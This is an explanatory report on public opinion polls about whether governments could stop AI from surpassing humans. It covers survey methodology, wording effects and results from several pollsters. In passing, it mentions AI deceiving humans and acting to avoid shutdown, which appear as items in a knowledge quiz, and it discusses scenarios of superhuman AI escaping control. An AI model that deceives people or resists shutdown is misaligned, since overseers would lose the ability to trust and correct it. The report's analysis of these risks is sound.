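# Public belief that governments could stop AI from surpassing humans: what polls show, and how answers differ by age

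## What is being measured, and how to read a poll about it

This report covers whether people think governments could keep artificial intelligence (AI) from becoming more capable than humans, even if governments would never choose to do so. People can hold this belief whether or not they support a ban. Pollsters have rarely asked about it directly. They have far more often asked about related matters, such as trust in government, so figures on this topic mean little without the question that produced them.

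Superhuman AI is AI that clearly exceeds the best human performance across almost all mental tasks. Politicians and campaigners usually call it superintelligence, but their definitions differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", so it could cover a system that doesn't outperform the best human at anything.

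Governments could halt AI in several ways, and each has been publicly proposed. The simplest is a legal ban on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, a US senator, and Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, proposed one in September 2026, along with a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, which the government says is not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has gathered more than 71,000 signatures for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. Other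 proposals would restrict computing hardware or its use. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) describes a bill to block new AI data centres until safeguards exist. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, a level that some existing models slightly exceed, and to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Their plan would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these let developers do more with the same chips.

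### Four beliefs

Four separate beliefs tend to run together in talk about whether anyone can stop AI:

- Belief that a halt is possible: governments are able to stop AI from becoming more capable than humans, whether or not they will.
- Expectation of prevention: such AI will in fact not be built, for whatever reason.
- Confidence in government: a government will act on AI and do it competently.
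- Control after building: people could keep a very capable AI system under control once it exists.

The term "perceived controllability" covers all four beliefs and is too loose to describe the answer to any single poll question. The invented respondents below illustrate the different combinations of these beliefs that people could hold.

| Invented respondent | Halt possible | Prevention expected | Confidence in government | Control after building |
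|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse who thinks governments could close the big computing centres within a year, and that none will, for fear of falling behind | Yes | No | No | No |
| A builder who thinks no law could stop superhuman AI, but that the technology will stall long before it gets there | No | Yes | No | No |
| A civil servant who expects her own government to regulate AI quickly and well, and thinks someone will build the thing in secret anyway | No | No | Yes | No |
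| A programmer who thinks a halt is hopeless and also unnecessary, since people can always pull the plug | No | No | No | Yes |
| A retired officer who thinks a treaty can stop superhuman AI and will, which is lucky, because nobody could control it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A person's answer in one column of this table does not determine their answer in another. The nurse and the programmer, for example, both expect superhuman AI, but they disagree on everything that would matter to a legislator.

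Specialists hold some of these combinations too. Scher and colleagues are close to the nurse's position. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that the political will for it does not yet exist. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, is closer to the officer's. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, he argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, and that people would have no way to control a superintelligence if one appeared tomorrow. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) found a related split among the general public, with broad support for regulating AI but little trust in governments to do it well.

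Anyone who expects governments to prevent this must also think they can, so the first two beliefs differ only because people can expect prevention for other reasons, as the builder does. Ability and competence are harder to tell apart. A respondent who says governments could not stop AI may mean that the chips and knowledge are already too widespread for any state to contain, or that politicians never get anything done. The second answer is about confidence in government, and a reader can separate it from the first only if the pollster asked about both.

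### Who answered

Pollsters find respondents mainly through random samples or opt-in panels. For a random sample, they draw people by chance from a list that covers nearly everyone, typically home addresses, and invite only those people. Many firms recruit a standing panel this way and then send its members surveys online. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, often through an advertisement and usually for a reward, so nobody knows how likely a given adult was to end up in one. AI opinion research relies heavily on such volunteers. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that of 112 AI opinion studies, only 18% used random samples, and 43% recruited online without quotas or adjustments to make the group resemble the population.

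Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* directly compares the two kinds of sample. In the summer of 2021, Pew, a US polling organisation, gave the same questionnaire to almost 30,000 adults across three random panels and three opt-in samples. It then checked the answers against 28 facts known from official data, on topics such as voting and health. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults aged 18 to 29, the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points, based on the 25 facts available for subgroups.

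Pew traced much of the gap to what it calls bogus respondents, who hurry through for the reward and mostly click "yes". In the opt-in samples, 15% of the 18-to-29s answered "yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. Some of these people are probably not young. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* suggests that they may pick an age that gets them past the screening questions. As an example of the resulting error, it cites an opt-in poll from December 2023 in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same words to its own random panel a month later, 3% agreed.

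The same problem can affect a question about halting AI. Careless respondents who claim to be 22 and answer "yes" will make young people look confident if "yes" means that governments could stop AI, or fatalistic if it means that nobody could. An age gap in an opt-in poll therefore needs support from a random sample before anyone builds a theory on it.

The case for random samples also has weaknesses. Pew runs one of the panels it tested, and all three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that they include too many politically engaged people. That could easily skew answers about trust in government. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) argues that random sampling is no longer a useful signal of accuracy. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey. They may be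 right about samples of all adults, where Pew's fieldwork is now five years old and the gap was never enormous, but an error three times as large is harder to dismiss for under-30s.

However they recruit, pollsters get too many people from some groups and too few from others, and they correct for this by weighting. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, the pollster gives each of their answers double weight. This brings the group's share of the sample into line with its share of the population, but the overall result then depends more on a small number of people, so one unusual answer among them has a larger effect.

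### The margin of error

A random sample can differ from the population by luck alone. The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for this. For a simple random sample it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people asked. The square root is the typical size of a chance error. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a range wide enough to take in the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100.

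If 50% of the 2,000 people in a poll think governments could stop AI, p(1−p) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.000125, whose square root is about 0.0112. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.022, or ±2.2 percentage points. For an age group of 300 within the same poll, also at 50%, the same calculation gives ±5.7 points. The margin is widest at 50%. For an answer that 20% of the 300 gave, it would be ±4.5 points.

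Weighting widens both margins. Statisticians call the increase in variability the design effect, and the margin is multiplied by its square root. A hypothetical design effect of 1.5 would widen ±2.2 to ±2.7 and ±5.7 to ±6.9. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* notes that young people are among the groups less likely to respond. Results for young people often rest on fewer interviews than their share of the population would suggest.

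The margin of error is larger for a difference between two groups than for either group's figure, because both figures can be off. For two separate age groups of 300, each near 50%, the margin on the gap is about ±8 points before weighting and nearly ±10 with the design effect above. With samples of that size, a poll finding that 54% of the young and 47% of the old believe governments could stop AI from surpassing humans would be compatible with no difference between the groups.

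The formula covers only the luck of a random draw. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), an explainer from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, says it does not apply to opt-in polls. Some pollsters report a "credibility interval" for those instead, which looks the same but depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Even good random samples contain errors from people who refuse to take part or misunderstand the question. For elections, where polls can be checked against the result, Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* estimates from 10,443 polls that the real uncertainty is roughly double the reported margin. No vote will ever show how many people believe governments could stop AI, so the full error in polls on this topic will stay unknown.

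### Toplines, age breakdowns and "don't know"

A topline is the result for the whole sample, and an age breakdown shows the result for each age group. Press releases tend to lead with a single number from the topline. Dreksler and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% said the two were equal. Without the 43%, the public looks twice as pessimistic as optimistic.

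The share of people who answer "don't know" is the key figure to check in a poll on whether governments could stop AI, because the question is unfamiliar. Suppose 40% of respondents think governments could, 35% think they could not and 25% don't know. A pollster who leaves out the undecided can report a majority of 53% (40 out of 75), which is correct for those who gave an opinion, but only 40% of all respondents hold that view.

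Age groups can also appear to disagree when they differ only in how many people answer "don't know". Suppose adults under 30 split 45% "could", 45% "could not" and 10% "don't know", while those over 65 split 35%, 35% and 30%. The younger group is ten points more likely to think a halt is possible, but also ten points more likely to think it is impossible. Among people with an opinion, both groups are evenly split.

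### Opinions formed on the spot

Some of those who do pick a side had no view until the question came up. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that this is normal for survey respondents on most political issues. Its evidence includes a US study that asked the same people the same two questions in January and June 1980, one about getting along with Russia and the other about how many services the government should provide. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Each question ended with "or haven't you thought about this?", so people could say they had no view. About 17% were unsure about government services in January, and most of them placed themselves on the scale in June.

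An older explanation, from Philip Converse in 1964, was that many people have no opinion and politely pick an option almost at random. Zaller and Feldman think people more often have reasons on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment, including any that the questionnaire or the week's news has just raised. On this view, a respondent who happens to think of nuclear arms treaties will sincerely say that governments could stop AI. If a month later the same respondent thinks of illegal drugs, which governments everywhere ban but none has eliminated, they will say just as sincerely that governments could not.

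Answers about superhuman AI are probably less settled than answers about Russia and public services were in 1980, because those subjects were familiar, while superhuman AI is hypothetical and the words for it are still changing. Roll Call reported that in September 2026 President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A respondent who has picked up that usage may think a question about stopping superintelligence is about the chatbot on her phone. And if the news can change which reasons come to mind, a poll's overall result can move by several points from one poll to the next without anyone being persuaded.

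## Whether governments could stop it: the direct question

No known poll directly asks people whether governments could stop AI from becoming more capable than humans. One may well exist, since the polling company YouGov publishes new questions daily and other large firms have long archives. But without such a poll, there is no figure for how many people believe a halt is possible, and no way to calculate one from their answers to other questions.

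### The nearest questions

The closest match is a question about homework. In March 2023 the British research firm Public First polled 2,000 UK adults about AI and found that 61% thought nobody could keep children from doing their homework with it, and 47% thought a ban on these tools would be as pointless as one on calculators (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023, *What does the public think about AI?*). Still, 41% agreed with a homework ban. Since 61% and 41% add up to 102%, about 2% of the sample must have wanted a ban they thought impossible to enforce, and the real overlap is probably larger.

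The 61% is a poor guide to what people would say about superhuman AI. A child can use a chatbot at home, where no teacher will see it. Building superhuman AI takes buildings full of chips and the electricity to run them, which a government can find much more easily. On the other hand, an arms race could make AI development harder to stop, and schools face no such pressure. People could reasonably think that a ban on using AI for homework would fail and an AI treaty would work, or the reverse.

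Other pollsters have asked about the ability to control AI, but not about whether governments could stop it from surpassing humans. In September 2026, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* asked about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. That question is about companies and existing models. It also combines two tasks, so respondents who trust companies with only one can't answer accurately. The research group AI Impacts lists an older US survey in which 51% thought it likely that humans would not be able to control AI.

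In a more recent survey, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered US voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if someone built it. Because this result concerns control after the AI is built, people who gave the same answer could still disagree about whether governments could stop anyone from building it.

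Questions about what governments should do are even further from the direct question of whether they could stop AI from surpassing humans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 US adults consider it extremely or very important for their government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. People can hold that view while doubting that the government can do it. Similarly, *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, reports that 60% of British adults supported one in a January 2025 YouGov survey. Some of them may expect the ban to work, and others may want it even if it fails, much as people support laws against burglary without expecting burglary to end.

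### How the wording could move the answer

To fill this gap, a pollster would have to choose between words that seem interchangeable, such as "able to" and "will". The nurse in the earlier table, who thinks governments could act but won't, would answer yes to "Are governments able to stop it?" and no to "Will governments stop it?" Nobody can consistently say that governments will stop it but aren't able to, so "able to" should get at least as many yeses as "will". "Could" is riskier than either, because "governments could stop it" can mean that they have the power to or only that they might.

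"Governments" is also vague. It might mean all the world's governments acting together, the few that have leading AI companies on their territory, or the respondent's own. A British respondent thinking of her own government may say no because the best-known developers are American and Chinese, but yes if the question mentions a treaty between all the major powers. Americans' answers would probably vary less, because their government has legal authority over many of the leading companies. For the same reason, a pollster who asked about "your government" in both countries might find Americans more confident.

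Any government that can stop AI can also slow it, so more people should believe that governments could slow AI than that they could stop it. Polls on what people want show that they distinguish between the two. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down got 47%, and stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated got 30%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A poll that offered only "stop" and "carry on" would force people who prefer slowing down to pick one, and the result would depend on which they picked.

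Answers can depend on how long the halt has to last and when governments start. Preventing superhuman AI for five years is much easier than preventing it forever, and if the question gives no period, each respondent has to assume one. On timing, Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments need to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A reader who agrees with that title thinks a halt is possible today but may not be possible later, so she would answer yes if asked about this year and perhaps no if asked about 2035.

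Even the phrase "more capable than humans" can shift the result, because some people think AI is already there. When Public First asked British respondents in 2023 to compare the most advanced AI with various animals, the most common answer, at 27%, was a human adult. AI has improved enormously since then. A respondent who believes AI has already overtaken people will say that governments cannot prevent it, because it has already happened. Bryson Gillette reduced this problem by defining superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

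The answer options also matter. Public First asked people to agree or disagree that stopping children would be impossible, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Some of the 61% might have agreed that stopping them was possible if the statement had said that instead. Pollsters can check for this by giving each version to a random half of the sample, or they can put both views in one question and let people choose.

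Polls on a related topic suggest how much wording might change the figures. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a pause on certain kinds of AI development. Depending on the wording, 58% to 61% supported it and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked a similar question to test whether framing affected the result. It used more balanced text to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the questioner wants, and found 51% support.

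That is a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points, but wording may not explain all of it. The two organisations used different samples, and a clean test would have given each wording to a random half of the same sample. YouGov's own versions differed by only three points. Rethink Priorities called its results preliminary and warned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may pick up "pseudo-opinions", answers with no settled view behind them. Public opinion about a pause may have changed in the three years since, so the figures are now useful only as evidence about wording. They also concern support for a pause, and wording may affect beliefs about feasibility more, since most people have thought less about how governments could restrict the supply of chips than about whether AI worries them.

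A clearer question might read: "If the world's major governments agreed to stop anyone from building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, do you think they would or would not be able to prevent it for at least ten years?" Respondents would also need a "don't know" option. This wording specifies the time limit and which governments are meant, but it assumes that those governments have already agreed. For many people, getting China and the United States to agree is the part that seems impossible, so a pollster would need a second question about whether such an agreement could happen.

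### What Live Science readers chose, and what they wrote

An online poll by the science news site Live Science shows how easily the question of whether AI should be stopped gets confused with whether it could be. The site's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 1,787 readers had answered a question about whether AI should surpass human intelligence. Of these, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought the question didn't matter because AI would never get that far.

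The headline, however, is that readers believe it is too late to stop AI. This comes from the comments, where most people thought things had gone too far even for a delay. None of the poll options mentioned whether stopping was possible, so a reader could consistently vote to stop AI and comment that nobody can. The commenters may also have differed from the other voters, since most people who vote in a poll don't comment.

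Neither group represents the public. The voters were people who read a science site, saw this poll and cared enough to answer. They were not a random sample, so the size of the group does not make it representative. If worried readers are twice as likely to vote as relaxed ones, the poll will overrepresent worried readers however many people vote.

The 46% of Live Science readers who chose "stop" can't be compared directly with the 30% in the Quinnipiac poll, because the options differed. Quinnipiac offered a stop that would last until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. That is closer to what Live Science called a delay, which 30% of its readers chose. The readers may be more alarmed than Americans in general, but the gap between the two "stop" figures doesn't show that they are.

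The comments are still useful because they include people's reasons in their own words. They cannot show how common each reason is, especially since a journalist chose which comments to quote.

### Why people think a halt is impossible, and the replies

**Rival countries.** One Live Science reader called AI "an international arms race" and saw no good way to stop it. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) describes a similar concern, the fear of losing to China, as the main argument against regulation in the United States, and reports that President Trump and many Republicans want the country to develop AI first. But this is a reason for the United States not to stop alone, and it assumes the country could stop. It only becomes a reason to think a worldwide halt is impossible if China would also refuse to stop, or would cheat.

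Supporters of a treaty reply that no country benefits from building something it cannot control, so rivals have a shared reason to hold back. They can also point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test. The comparison has a serious weakness, because a single violation could be far more dangerous with AI. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later without causing a global disaster. But if one superhuman system could escape control and do irreversible harm, a treaty that stopped almost everyone would still have failed.

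Another reader wrote that "there's no shoving that genie back in the bottle". That is true of existing AI, since people all over the world have copies of powerful models and know how to train more. But governments would not have to erase this knowledge to prevent superhuman AI. Physicists have understood the principles of the atomic bomb for generations, but the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium holds most countries back. Restricting advanced chips could limit AI in the same way, because very few factories can make them.

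Chips are a weaker barrier than uranium in that better algorithms can make up for missing chips, while no discovery has made it possible to build a bomb without nuclear material. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. Research is harder to police than chips, which inspectors can count, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a laptop and email it abroad.

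**Secret work.** None of the readers quoted by Live Science raised this, but any treaty would have to deal with it, and some rough arithmetic shows where the difficulty lies. Take the 16 top-end chips that Scher and colleagues would let people keep unmonitored. A top-end chip of 2025 could perform around 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen chips would then manage

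16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second,

or about 2 × 10²³ in a year. They would need about five years to reach the forbidden size of 10²⁴ calculations, but only 18 days to reach 10²², where monitoring is supposed to start.

A small group could hide a minor violation but would struggle to hide a major one. A government with 10,000 hidden chips, however, could reach the forbidden size in about three days. Those chips would use roughly as much electricity as 10,000 American homes. Foreign intelligence services might notice that, but the government could disguise the site as an ordinary data centre or put it inside a military base. The success of a secret project would therefore depend mainly on whether other states could detect it, and better algorithms would make detection harder every year.

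Rusbridger argues in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* that the technology is moving so fast that even the people building it don't understand it, let alone lawmakers. This is a strong objection to detailed rules about how AI systems should behave, but a weaker one to a halt, because legislators can limit how many chips a company uses to train a model without understanding how the model works. They would still need advisers to tell them when better algorithms had made the limit too generous. People who share Rusbridger's doubts may be expressing low confidence in government more than a belief that the technology is unstoppable.

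Responding to a British poll on banning such systems, a columnist wrote in BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* that superintelligence is "certainly happening". The columnist wants it to happen and says that humanity has to get there, though safely. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not inevitable and that people still have a choice, and he offers a plan for preventing it. AGI is a common name for AI that matches humans at most mental work.

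Both writers have a stake in the answer. It suits an enthusiast to think resistance is hopeless, while Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose campaign for a prohibition needs supporters who think it can succeed. Members of the public may also judge what is possible partly by what they would like. If many do, a poll on whether governments could stop AI would partly measure how people feel about AI, and pollsters would have to ask about those feelings separately to distinguish them from beliefs about what governments can do.

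People who doubt that governments could halt AI may still see value in milder measures. Another Live Science reader suggested heavy taxes on AI models that companies keep to themselves, plus a tax that rises with the size of the model a developer trains. The reader who had called AI an arms race with no good way to stop it replied that these were good ideas, and that it would be great to shift incentives away from AGI and towards making existing systems more usable. In a poll, that person would probably say that governments cannot stop AI from surpassing humans, but might well say that they can slow it down.

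## Whether people expect superhuman AI to be built, and to stay under control

Most Americans expect someone to develop superhuman AI, and fewer than a quarter expect anything to prevent it, according to a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, gives the full results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, summarises them in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

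Survey respondents read descriptions of two levels of AI, then said how they thought development would turn out. Expert-level AI meant systems that work towards complicated goals on their own and match skilled professionals at many kinds of work, such as running a research project from start to finish. The description of superhuman AI matched the definition given earlier and included examples such as designing even better AI systems.

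| | Prevented | Developed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Superhuman AI | 23% | 67% | 11% |

Anyone who expects AI never to reach expert level should also expect it never to become superhuman. If everyone answered consistently, about 8% of the sample think AI will match human experts but never become superhuman. Some of them may be counting on governments to step in after seeing what expert-level AI can do. Others may think the technology can't advance beyond that level.

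"Developed" also covers more than one outcome. About half of respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Bryson Gillette reports that this was still the most common answer for superhuman AI, but fewer than half chose it.

### Why the 23% does not measure belief in a halt

Bryson Gillette attributes prevention to either "technological progress" or the government, and the first presumably means that progress stops. The 23% therefore includes people like the builder in the earlier table, who thinks the technology will stall and that no law could stop it, as well as people like the retired officer, who expects a treaty to work.

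Because the question was about what will happen, the 67% would include both the nurse, who thinks governments could act but won't, and people who think governments are powerless.

We can infer little from the 23% total about how many people think governments could prevent superhuman AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 23 percentage points came from people who expect governments to prevent it. Those people must think governments could do so, which means at least 10% of the public would hold that belief. Everyone else could hold it too without contradicting their answers, because they might think governments could act but won't, or won't need to. The share of the public who hold the belief could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

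The 23% may also not have meant that superhuman AI would never exist. The survey separately asked when each kind of AI would be developed, with "never" as an option, and Bryson Gillette reports that very few people gave that answer. Many of the 23% must therefore have given a date for superhuman AI, or said they weren't sure when it would come, even though they expected it to be prevented. They may have understood "prevented" as "delayed". They may also have had no settled view, as Zaller and Feldman would predict for such an unfamiliar subject.

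The descriptions could have pushed answers in the other direction by making it easier to picture a company building superhuman AI than a government stopping it. Respondents read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought the step up from expert-level AI could take only months or even weeks. They also read about critics who warn of extreme risks, but not about any government plan to restrict the technology.

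There is a smaller doubt about the sample. Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel, and describes all of them as randomly selected. The methodology note does not explain how the panel's members joined, so it may have been an opt-in panel. The reported margin of error, ±2.2 points, also does not account for weighting. The finding that far more people expect development than prevention still holds, because the gap is 44 points.

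### Two measures of knowledge, two opposite results

People who know more about AI are either less or more likely to expect prevention, depending on how knowledge is measured. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate their own knowledge and also tested them on which of 16 abilities AI already had. At least 12 correct answers counted as a high score, and 7 or fewer as a low one.

| Group | Expects prevention of superhuman AI | Expects development |
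|---|---|---|
| High test score | 15% | 77% |
| Moderate test score | 24% | 66% |
| Low test score | 31% | 54% |
| Says they have no AI knowledge | 20% | 57% |
| Says they have a basic understanding | 17% | 70% |
| Says they have working knowledge | 24% | 70% |
| Says they have advanced or expert knowledge | 36% | 59% |

The 16-point gap between high and low scorers on the test is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, the margin of error on the gap is roughly ±6 points, or 7 to 8 points with a design effect of 1.5. Leaving out the undecided widens the gap slightly, to 20 points (16% against 36%).

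One likely reason for the contradiction is that people are poor judges of their own knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 US adults whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. Yet daily users got only 49% of the statements right and all adults got 48%, about the same as guessing if everyone had to pick an answer.

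This explains how the two measures can differ, but not why self-described experts expect prevention more than other people do. If their ratings were purely random, their answers would look like everyone else's.

Age explains only part of the pattern. Younger adults were more likely to claim advanced knowledge, high scorers were more often 55 or over, and 28% of under-55s expected prevention, compared with 14% of older adults. Since 47% of high scorers were 55 or over, age alone would put the share of them expecting prevention at about 21%, but it was 15%. Even if every self-described expert were under 55, age alone would put their share at 28%, below the actual 36%, unless the youngest adults were far above the average for under-55s.

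Careless answering may account for more. Someone hurrying through a survey can claim to be an expert and then pick "prevented" without thinking. Some answers from respondents who said they worked in AI or machine learning hint at this. Of these respondents, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support, so some must have supported both.

One problem with the test is that it partly measures how impressed people are by AI. Just under half of respondents knew that AI can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. People who credit AI with many abilities will get such questions right and will also find it easier to believe that superhuman AI is coming. However, Bryson Gillette included some abilities that AI lacked, such as feeling genuine emotions and running a successful company, so saying yes to everything would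 not have produced a high score.

The test covered what AI can do, so some self-described experts may know relevant things it missed, such as how easily a government could cut off the supply of chips or whether current methods will keep improving. An engineer at a chip factory might score badly and still have good reasons to expect prevention. But there is no sign that the group includes many such people, and Bryson Gillette found that people claiming the most experience tended to have similar views to low scorers. The 36% is weak evidence of what informed people expect. The test result is better evidence, though it mainly shows that people who recognise what AI can already do also expect it to go further.

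### When people expect it to arrive

The public has long expected human-level AI to arrive soon. In a 2018 US survey described in *High-level machine intelligence*, respondents put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 54%. The survey defined it as machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is less demanding than beating the best human.

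In a March 2023 poll, Public First asked UK adults when an AI as smart as a human would first exist. The median answer was the 2030s, and 21% thought one already did. When the firm asked Americans a similar question, 56% in 2023 and 55% in 2024 expected it by the end of the 2030s. In 2024, 28% said it had already happened. Public First also asked that year about AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human, and around half expected it by the 2040s.

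These polls predate most of the progress that would inform an answer today, but they exposed a problem that also affects newer polls, which is that people disagree about what being as smart as a human involves. When Public First asked British respondents what an AI would have to do to qualify, the most common answer, at 49%, was that it would have to feel emotions. Someone with that view could watch AI outperform scientists and lawyers and still say it was not as smart as a human.

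By autumn 2025, Americans seemed to expect even more powerful AI, and sooner. The Future of Life Institute reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

Later that month, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found the opposite in a poll of 1,770 US adults conducted between 23 and 27 October. According to Android Central, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If that figure and the 67% who expected superhuman AI are both accurate, at least 28% of Americans expect AI to exceed the best humans at virtually every mental task and also think it will probably never surpass human intelligence.

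Some of those people may count emotions as part of intelligence, as many of Public First's respondents did. Others may have agreed with whatever statement they were shown. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 64% also thought it likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, so at least a quarter of the sample must have called both statements likely. Both could be true if AI matches people but does not surpass them, but it seems doubtful that a quarter of Americans hold such a precise forecast.

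Expectations are much lower when the question is more concrete. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and asked them to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, now and a decade from now. The table shows the percentage who said AI was, or would be, better than the professionals.

| Task | Better now | Better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
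| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

YouGov asked about 22 abilities, and no majority expected AI to be better than professionals at any of them by 2036. Respondents expected almost no improvement on some tasks. Each person rated a random 15 of the abilities, so about 750 people answered each item and changes of two or three points could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the figures are so low. An AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks would have to be better than professional researchers at research, and only 28% expected that within ten years. Yet six months earlier, 49% had expected superhuman AI within five years.

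The difference probably comes from the questions, since expectations seem unlikely to have collapsed in those six months while AI was visibly improving. The Future of Life Institute's respondents had read about companies racing towards a powerful new technology, while YouGov's had to think about whether a machine would be a better surgeon or judge. People may readily accept that superhuman AI is coming but doubt that it could do most of the things that would involve. There was a hint of the same pattern in Public First's 2023 poll in the United States, where only 29% thought AI would be able to produce a new scientific discovery in the next ten years.

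Even a question about what robots will be able to do can be about the technology alone. Our World in Data publishes results from a repeated survey in which people can answer that robots will be able to develop higher intelligence than humans, that they never will, or that most already have. Someone who expects a worldwide ban could consistently give the first answer, because a ban would not change what robots could become if anyone were allowed to build them.

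These contradictions make it hard to say what share of the public expects superhuman AI. They also matter for polls on whether governments could stop it, because someone who thinks AI will never be a better scientist than a person has had little reason to consider that question.

### Whether people could control it

Pollsters have asked more often whether advanced AI is dangerous than whether people could control it. The most direct recent result on control comes from September 2026, when 61% of registered US voters said they expected humans to have little or no control over superintelligent AI.

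The Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026 found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. This concern does not necessarily mean that people expect to lose control of AI, because a system can also threaten survival while doing what its owner wants, for instance if a terrorist uses it to design a weapon.

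Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The share of Americans who doubt that people could control AI may be higher than 33%, because a respondent may think that both dangers are serious and that the human one will come first. CBS News, which didn't make people choose, found in the same month that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

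In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 17% were almost certain it could, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. This poll also did not distinguish between an AI escaping control and people misusing one.

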